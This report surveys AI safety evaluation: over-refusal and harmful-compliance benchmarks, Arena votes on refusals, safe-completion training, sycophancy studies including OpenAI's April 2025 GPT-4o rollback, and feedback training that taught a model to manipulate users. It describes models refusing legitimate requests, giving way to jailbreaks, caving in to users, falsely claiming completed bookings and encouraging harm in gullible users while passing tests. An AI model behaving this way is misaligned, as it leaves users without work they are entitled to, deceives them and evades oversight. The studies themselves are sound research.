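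## Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A model may decline a question because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because it judges the request dangerous. In the second case, what the voter wants may conflict with other people's safety.

### One refusal rate, two errors

Harmful compliance and over-refusal are separate errors, and a single refusal rate mixes them. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests the model helps with, and *o* the share of harmless requests it declines. Its refusal rate is then

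r = h(1 − c) + (1 − h)o

Many combinations of *c* and *o* give the same *r*. Suppose two models each get the same 100 requests, of which 20 are harmful:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful compliance | 5% | 80% |
| Over-refusal | 1.25% | 20% |

Model P nearly always refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Model Q refuses a fifth of each, so its refusals are no better than random at separating the two. A test with only harmful requests would show that Q complies with most of them, but not that it also refuses harmless ones.

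### The main tests

XSTest has 450 prompts and pairs harmless ones that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones. The labels are sometimes debatable. One example labelled unsafe in Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues' *HELM Safety* is about starting a truck after losing the keys, but the truck's owner could have a legitimate reason to ask.

OR-Bench applies the same idea to about 80,000 prompts, and researchers often use OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of especially difficult harmless prompts. Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* page has a small sample of 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts. A model gets a point for answering a harmless prompt or refusing a toxic one. A model that refused every prompt would score 0.5, as would one that answered every prompt. An early-2024 version of GPT-4 scored 0.92, but readers can't tell from that score alone whether it more often refused harmless prompts or answered toxic ones.

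StrongREJECT contains only forbidden requests. Its grader gives refusals a harm score of zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are, so a vague answer counts as less harmful than a usable one. Most of the recent models in XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* do well on it.

HELM Safety combines XSTest with four other tests, including HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. These are some of the scores that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists for November 2025, where 1 is the safest:

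| Model | Weights | HarmBench | XSTest | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

All six models score between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest, so it can no longer separate them. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated. Stanford AIMS also marks HarmBench as saturated, although the six models' scores range from 0.40 to 0.98. Most of that range is lost in the average, where Grok 4 still scored 0.84 despite doing badly on HarmBench.

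High scores on plain requests can also be misleading. When Kaiyom and colleagues added automatically generated jailbreak text to HarmBench prompts, scores fell by about 26% on average. One of their graders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed to grade about 27% of one model's HarmBench answers, mainly because it refused to judge harmful text.

### FORTRESS and the trade-off

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measured both how often models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Experienced red-teamers (people who attack models to find their weaknesses) wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. For each one, they also wrote a harmless prompt on the same subject, such as a request for the history of a famous robbery.

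Each adversarial prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains specific harmful content. Three LLM judges vote on every question, and the percentage of "yes" verdicts is the answer's risk score. A model that discusses the subject without giving usable details can therefore get a low risk score without refusing. The automated risk verdicts agreed with human ones 89% of the time. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts the model declines.

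Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts, gives risk and over-refusal scores for 26 models from 2024 and 2025. The Spearman correlation between the two scores, calculated from that table, is −0.78. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score (13.0) and the highest over-refusal (21.1%). DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score (74.4) and the lowest over-refusal (0.5%).

The correlation is strong, but developers can reduce over-refusal and risk at the same time. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic cut over-refusal from 21.1% to 4.5%, while the risk score rose from 13.0 to 38.0. Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both measures, with 1.9% over-refusal and a risk score of 24.8. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on both.

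On Scale AI's chart, 22 of the 57 entries now have risk scores below 20, and the lowest is 8.2. But the newer entries list only risk, so readers can't tell whether a model with a score of 8 has excellent judgement or refuses any request that mentions chemistry.

### Open and closed models

The seven open models in the table of 26 had an average risk score of 48 and declined 2.7% of harmless prompts. The 19 closed models had an average risk score of 36 and declined 5.0%. The open models were therefore more permissive, which made them worse on harmful requests and better on harmless ones.

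The risk scores of open and closed models overlap a lot. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, had the fifth-lowest risk score, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was riskier than six of the seven open models. As with honesty, the developer's choices seem to matter more than whether the weights are public.

Results for 2026 cover harmful compliance and over-refusal unevenly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, a closed model, combines high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests with "among the lowest over-refusal rates" of any recent model. Claude Sonnet 5 shows the older trade-off, since Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity but also refused more legitimate ones. These are a developer's tests of its own models, so they can't show how open and closed models compare. In XSafeAI, which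 includes both kinds, GPT-5.2 had the highest average safe rate, at 91.6%, and the open Qwen3-VL did very badly on a test of social bias, which is a different problem from refusing the wrong requests.

Over-refusal can also come from software around the model. Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Claude Fable 5 itself on everyday safety topics, but it also runs separate classifiers that block some requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites a report by Vals AI, an evaluation company, that the deployed system refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. On another test, the system refused about 35% of tasks, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. A score that includes such fallback answers reflects both models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger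 more often than those of Opus 5.

An open model has no such layer unless whoever runs it adds one. A fair comparison of open and closed models therefore has to specify whether it tests the weights or the whole product.

### How Arena voters treat refusals

Refusals were too rare in the clinicians' data to affect their votes much, but Arena's data contain thousands. Pasch analysed 49,938 single-turn battles and sorted the answers into five types. A refusal gives no real answer, while a disclaimer expresses a reservation and then attempts the task. Either can be ethical (because the request is harmful or inappropriate) or technical (because the model lacks the information or ability). Everything else is an ordinary answer. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier labelled 88% of a held-out set correctly.

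A second study, Pasch (2025), *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same battles to two LLM judges. The table shows how often each type of answer won.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins with people | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1% | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 43% | 44% |
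| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 27% | 24% |

When people judged the answers, ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. Against an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won 4% of the time and a technical one 13%. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of the answers and their similarity to the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

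The wording of refusals may explain some of this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 3,200 answers and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, which blames the user. Pasch found that ethical refusals did better when they were longer or engaged with the specific request.

Voters were only slightly more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request was clearly sensitive. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew these refusals. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of battles and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Voters were most tolerant of refusals on hate and illegal activity, which still won only 15% to 17% of battles.

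A controlled study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), found similar evidence. The way a chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained about 0.04%. If Arena voters judge responses similarly, their votes are a poor measure of whether a model refuses the right requests.

### LLM judges are more lenient

The LLM judges called far fewer ties than people did, which raises all their win rates, so the ratio of wins to losses is a better comparison. For ethical refusals, this ratio was 0.16 with human judges, 0.46 with Llama 3 70B and 0.62 with GPT-4o. For technical refusals, the ratios were much closer, at 0.35, 0.37 and 0.45 respectively.

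The judges were therefore more lenient specifically towards refusals on ethical grounds. Pasch suggests that they learned to favour such answers from their own safety training, which is plausible, though the study didn't test it. So a cautious model could rank higher on a leaderboard with an LLM judge than on Arena, at least with judges of that generation. Neither leaderboard would show whether the caution was justified, and Pasch deliberately took no position on how often models should refuse.

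### What the mix of prompts does to a rating

About 3% of early Arena requests were flagged as unsafe, so *h* is about 0.03, and the part of the refusal formula for harmless requests matters far more than the part for harmful ones.

Suppose Model P from the example competes on Arena against an otherwise identical model whose harmful compliance is 80% instead of 5%. The two respond differently to 2.25% of prompts. In Pasch's data, refusals of flagged prompts lost about 80% of the battles that had a winner. If P loses at that rate on those prompts and the models split the rest evenly, the more dangerous model will be rated about 5 points higher.

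If P's opponent differed only in its over-refusal rate, 20% instead of 1.25%, the two would respond differently to about 18% of prompts. Refusals of unflagged prompts lost almost 90% of decided battles, so P would lead by about 50 points. Serious over-refusal can therefore lower a rating substantially, while extreme harmful compliance raises it by a small amount that is easy to miss.

These figures treat flagged prompts as harmful and unflagged ones as harmless, which is only roughly true. The moderation tool can miss a dangerous request or flag a crime novel. Ordinary chat also contains few prompts likely to trigger over-refusal, so real differences between current models will usually be much smaller than 50 points.

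We can compare this with real models by matching FORTRESS scores to Arena ranks from 22 November 2026. The table includes ten models from 2024 and 2025 that have closely matching versions on both leaderboards.

| Model | Weights | Arena rank | FORTRESS risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | closed | 95 | 61.7 | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | closed | 128 | 24.8 | 1.9% |
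| o1 | closed | 168 | 19.4 | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | closed | 169 | 18.1 | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 175 | 74.4 | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 207 | 38.0 | 4.5% |
| o3-mini | closed | 231 | 30.1 | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 252 | 20.6 | 6.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 260 | 40.1 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 274 | 44.8 | 2.2% |

Across ten models, a better Arena rank had a correlation of +0.37 with lower over-refusal and only +0.15 with lower risk. Chance could easily produce either correlation in a sample this small, and neither takes capability into account. The pattern fits the calculation, but it is weak evidence.

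The penalty for refusing also affects competition between developers. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to model which answers users choose. Closed models gave better answers overall but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for users with risky requests. A developer could therefore win some votes just by refusing less often than its rivals.

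### Answering safely in part

Many requests have both legitimate and dangerous uses. A model could give background and safety advice but leave out the steps that would enable harm. In August 2025 OpenAI described training GPT-5 to do this with a method it calls safe-completion.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that older training taught models to judge the user's apparent intent and then either comply fully or refuse. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details in reply to a neutrally worded request about pyrotechnics, but refused a request for the same information in more suspicious wording. The new method scores the answer instead. One reward model rates its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1, another rates its safety *s* from 0 to 1, and the reward for reinforcement learning is

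r = h × s

(Here *h* and *r* have different meanings from those in the refusal formula.) Because the reward multiplies helpfulness (*h*) by safety (*s*), no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. In an invented example, a complete answer to a dangerous request has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe partial answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6. If the two scores were added instead, the dangerous answer would get 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

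The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe-completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful for all three kinds of request.

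Human reviewers then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Same model, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion) | 90% | 56% |

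The first two rows are better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, because those models differ in many other ways. These rows suggest that a developer can gain helpfulness votes on sensitive requests without increasing harmful compliance, and perhaps while slightly reducing it. The remaining failures were also milder, as reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers from the safe-completion version.

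Some of the gain in the automated results comes from the scoring. The four-point helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition, so replacing "I can't help with that" with safety advice raises the score even if the user wanted neither. The largest gain, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, where this matters most. Safety also declined slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. Since OpenAI tested its own method, a replication by another group would be valuable.

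Other user studies support the basic idea. *Let Them Down Easy!* found that, among strategies that withheld something, users reacted least negatively to partial compliance and most negatively to direct refusals. In Pasch's study, responses with ethical disclaimers won 38% of their battles, but only 27% of those against ordinary answers. Such responses are not necessarily safe, however, since a model can warn the user and then provide everything they asked for.

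A model can also make its refusals more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. But people were still slightly less satisfied overall than those who encountered no refusals, and they rated refusals below even made-up answers.

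Better wording and partial answers can therefore reduce the penalty for refusing, but not remove it. Under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse when a user clearly states an intent to cause harm, even if the information would normally be allowed. A less careful model that answers will probably win that user's vote.

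## Sycophancy

A model can lose votes by contradicting a user, just as it can by refusing. If voters prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their votes will score agreement highly, and a model trained against that reward model will become more agreeable. There is evidence for each step, but the effects are smaller and less uniform than this simple account suggests.

### Four ways to agree too much

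Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for four behaviours:

- **Biased feedback.** The assistants praised an argument, poem or maths solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less when the user disliked it.
- **Biased answers.** When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.
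- **Caving in.** After a correct or incorrect answer, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 then changed its answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 did so 86% of the time. Changes from right to wrong were more common than the reverse.
- **Repeating mistakes.** Users asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with this, although they could name the real poet when asked.

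All five assistants had been through training on human feedback, so the researchers went on to examine whether that feedback rewarded sycophancy.

### What voters reward

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had used to train its assistants. Crowd workers had already chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted people's choices with a regression:

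P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The αs are weights, like the γs in style control. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data did.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

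This analysis doesn't separate agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), makes that distinction. The team used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score how agreeable each answer was, from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched those of most human labellers 92% of the time. The team applied this method to Anthropic's dataset, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

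| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When two Arena answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Some of those wins were deserved because agreeing was right, as when the user made a valid factual claim, where the gap was +14.2 points.

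The worrying result is the +23.4-point gap on Arena for invalid claims about morals or relationships. A typical claim might be that reading a partner's messages is fine. The gap for such claims was only +3.4 in Anthropic's dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred pushback. Arena voters also favoured agreement more when the stakes were high (+16.3) than when they were low (+7.8).

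Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not always encourage flattery. They think the differences depend partly on what people believe they are doing when they give feedback. An Arena visitor picks a personal favourite, whereas a Community Alignment annotator takes part in a study of values. The Arena setting is the relevant one for leaderboards.

To roughly estimate the effect on ratings, suppose a quarter of Arena requests contain a claim the model could agree with, and one of two otherwise equal models is always more agreeable on those requests. If that model wins 59% of those comparisons and half of the rest, it wins 52% overall, which is a lead of about 16 points. That would matter near the top of the board, where 34 points separated first place from fifteenth. The estimate is generous because real models are often equally agreeable and some of the 59% reflects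 better answers.

### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when truth and agreement conflict directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that all cells have a nucleus, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of reply:

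- a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me"
- a correction with an explanation
- a persuasive paragraph agreeing with the user

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive paragraph supporting a misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the persuasive paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time.

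The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. A one-line correction contains so little information that a reward model that favours detail would reject it whether or not it also rewarded truth. The 45% figure is better evidence because both replies are full paragraphs, but that comparison still favours the falsehood. The researchers prompted a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 versions of each false paragraph and used another reward model to pick the best, but did no such selection for the corrections.

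Crowd workers compared the same explained corrections and false paragraphs, with five people judging each pair. Without being able to look anything up, they also tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride at stake. The test therefore measures whether people can spot a falsehood more than whether they enjoy being agreed with. A user defending their own belief might choose the falsehood more often.

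### From reward model to trained model

A reward model can favour some sycophantic answers without making the trained model more sycophantic overall, because it also rewards many other qualities. In one test, Sharma and colleagues had a model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy, biased answers and repeated mistakes, but by less than when the same reward model scored conversations that began with a request for truthful answers.

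Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes as its reinforcement learning progressed. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed too. Consistent with this, *Safetywashing* found that more capable models were more sycophantic even without preference training.

In a third experiment, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, they generated 4,096 answers and used Claude 2's reward model to choose one. The chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With a perfect judge, which always picked a truthful answer if there was one, the figure was about 25%. The reward model therefore often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

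LLM judges can introduce the same pressure through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities, including empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony criteria rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

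The researchers then trained two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for each of 20 qualities. One copy's grading criteria emphasised the quality and the other's emphasised its opposite. For each prompt, the copy wrote eight answers, a judge graded them against that copy's criteria, and training made the above-average answers more likely. After 1,000 steps, copies trained towards the qualities wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for copies trained towards the opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 qualities and grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000.

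This shows that training can amplify a bias nobody intended to reward. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers deliberately picked qualities likely to cause it. When they picked 20 qualities at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. A developer who uses LLM judges can therefore raise or lower sycophancy by changing the criteria.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

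The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began rolling out on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

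An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer's advantage is

0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.5*w* = 0.2 − 0.7*w*

The candid answer gets the higher reward when *w* is below about 0.29. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

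OpenAI's usual pre-release tests looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage, and which of two responses users prefer, which is much the same judgement as an Arena vote. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

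The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It had already promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training techniques to steer models away from sycophancy.

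The episode is strong evidence that user preference can fail as a safety check, because the preference data supported releasing the model and OpenAI withdrew it within days. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because several things changed together and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

### Flattery about personal conduct

Most of Sharma's tests have a correct answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied social sycophancy, in which a model endorses what users have done or how they see themselves. When asked for personal advice, the 11 models tested affirmed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and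 Google's Gemini 1.5 ranked lowest for sycophancy, according to Stocktwits.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

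This is the most direct evidence for a trade-off between preference and a safety-relevant disposition. Unlike Sharma's crowd workers, these participants judged answers about themselves, and they preferred the version that served them worse. The result also fits the large gap on Arena for invalid claims about morals and relationships. But the participants discussed personal conflicts, while nearly a third of Arena prompts concern programming, where flattery doesn't help the code work. In a separate study of four preference datasets, Cheng and colleagues found more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe those differences as small.

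### Current models

Sycophancy remains widespread. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies on decisions people were considering. Every model gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it, and on average every model agreed with and flattered users. Siding with the user isn't always a fault, since some initial leanings are sensible, but this is unlikely to explain the results for all the models.

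The same study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, even though Arena ratings have risen a great deal. If higher ratings generally required more sycophancy, newer models should have been more sycophantic. However, Vladimir Gubailovsky of the Russian magazine TechInsider reports that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that three had grown, including agreeing with users.

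Models differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 prompts written to invite undeserved agreement, and the rate of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly agreed in 24.3% of cases, close to the average. This wide range suggests that developers have a lot of control over the behaviour.

*SPINE* (2026) measures how often models abandon an initially correct position when a user pressures them over many turns. Every model gave in more often as the conversation went on. Among commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave in least often. Models resisted better when the user wanted something unethical than when the user had a fact wrong, perhaps because developers have put more work into refusals.

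Sycophancy also varies by language, at least in smaller open models. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that six such models assigned to ready-made agreeing and disagreeing answers in 38 languages. Agreement was 11 to 36 percentage points more common in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which hardly appear in assistant training, than in widely used ones. The gap was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. Because the models didn't write their own answers, the rates may differ from what users would see.

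### Tests that disagree

A model can rank very differently on different sycophancy tests. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability problems, and Gemini 3 Flash resisted them best. But it had a sycophancy rate of 68% on a 100-item version of SYCON-Bench, which tests sycophancy in longer conversations. That was the highest rate listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*. GPT-5.2 scored 53%, and GPT-4o, the model in OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy episode, scored 34%. With 100 items, each figure has a margin of error of about nine or ten points, too small to explain the difference between 68% and 34%.

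The two tests probably measure different things. A model can stick to its own calculation and still back down in an argument about opinions. The title of an expert survey by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), cited in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), describes sycophancy as "a fragmented construct". A correlation between ratings and one sycophancy test may therefore not hold for another.

Rankings from small tests are also weak evidence. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 came first of 16 models on Typebulb's sycophancy test, with 4.5 out of 5. The test has only eight prompts and uses one Gemini model as the judge.

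### Sycophancy scores and Arena ratings

Artificial Analysis rated Gemini 4 Argon the most sycophantic model in its AA-PersonalityBench of October 2026, and Grok 4.7 among the least. Argon ranked second on Arena in November, which fits the idea that flattery wins votes. It also had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so a low hallucination rate doesn't rule out sycophancy.

On the other hand, Anthropic's models did well on both SPINE and Typebulb's test, and the company also had a model in Arena's top ten. Two models far apart on Arena had similar sycophancy rates on SYCON-Bench. Gemini 3 Pro, ranked 24th in November, had a rate of 53%, and Llama 4 Maverick, ranked 260th, had 58%.

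A few pairs like these can't support a correlation, but *Pressure Reveals Character* allows an indirect estimate. Its sycophancy score, where higher means less sycophantic, has a correlation of 0.89 with the study's general alignment factor. The study's overall alignment score has a correlation of about 0.53 with Arena ratings. If we treat the factor and the overall score as the same thing, and assume that ratings and sycophancy are related only through it, the expected correlation is

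0.89 × 0.53 ≈ +0.47

so higher-rated models would be less sycophantic. Without the second assumption, the two known correlations still limit the third to

0.47 ± √[(1 − 0.89²)(1 − 0.53²)]

or between about +0.09 and +0.86. Sampling error makes the true range wider. If the 0.53 were really nearer 0.1, the bottom of its interval, the correlation between rating and low sycophancy could be negative.

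Capability could explain most of this, since the earlier figures imply that capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.62 × 0.72 × 0.89 ≈ +0.40. The corresponding figure for the open models of 2024 was −0.42, so the sign can change with the models and the test even if voters' preferences stay the same.

A direct comparison of sycophancy scores with Arena ratings would be better. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* has scores for 102 models, enough that a correlation of only 0.2 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers could match those scores to ratings with and without style control, then adjust for capability and developer.

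Even a good comparison would miss some of the sycophancy that users encounter. Conversations in Arena's early data averaged 1.3 turns, so voters rarely saw a model give way after ten rounds of pressure. Many assistants also store information about their users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the prompt, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made almost no difference on average. Two models that are equally candid with anonymous voters could therefore differ greatly in how candid they are with users whose profiles they have.

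## Manipulation of users and resistance to being manipulated

A model that has information about its users can flatter them more effectively and learn which of them are easiest to influence. Safety tests use "manipulation" both for this and for the separate problem of people manipulating the model, either by pressuring it in conversation or by planting instructions in an email or web page that it reads (prompt injection). A chatbot that never pressures anyone may still follow a stranger's planted instructions, so a good result on one problem is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

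Voters who notice that a model is manipulating them can vote against it, but if the manipulation works, they may be pleased with the answer. Arena voters report only which response they prefer. In interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers asked people whether either of two chatbot responses felt manipulative or deceptive before asking which one they preferred.

Votes are an even worse guide to whether a model resists manipulation. A voter who pressures a model into giving a forbidden answer will probably reward it, because they got what they wanted. Planted instructions are probably rare in ordinary chat battles, and a successful attack may not be visible in the answer.

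### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, and each round of training made well-rated replies more likely. The model learned different bad habits in four kinds of conversation:

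- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
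- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

In these experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. For the therapy conversations, the researchers ran another version in which only 2% of users rewarded it. Short descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when the descriptions did not call the exploitable users gullible.

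Average scores hide this kind of targeting. If a model misbehaves with all of the exploitable 2% of users and no one else, its overall rate is only 2%, and a test that includes no such users will miss the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored no worse than the original.

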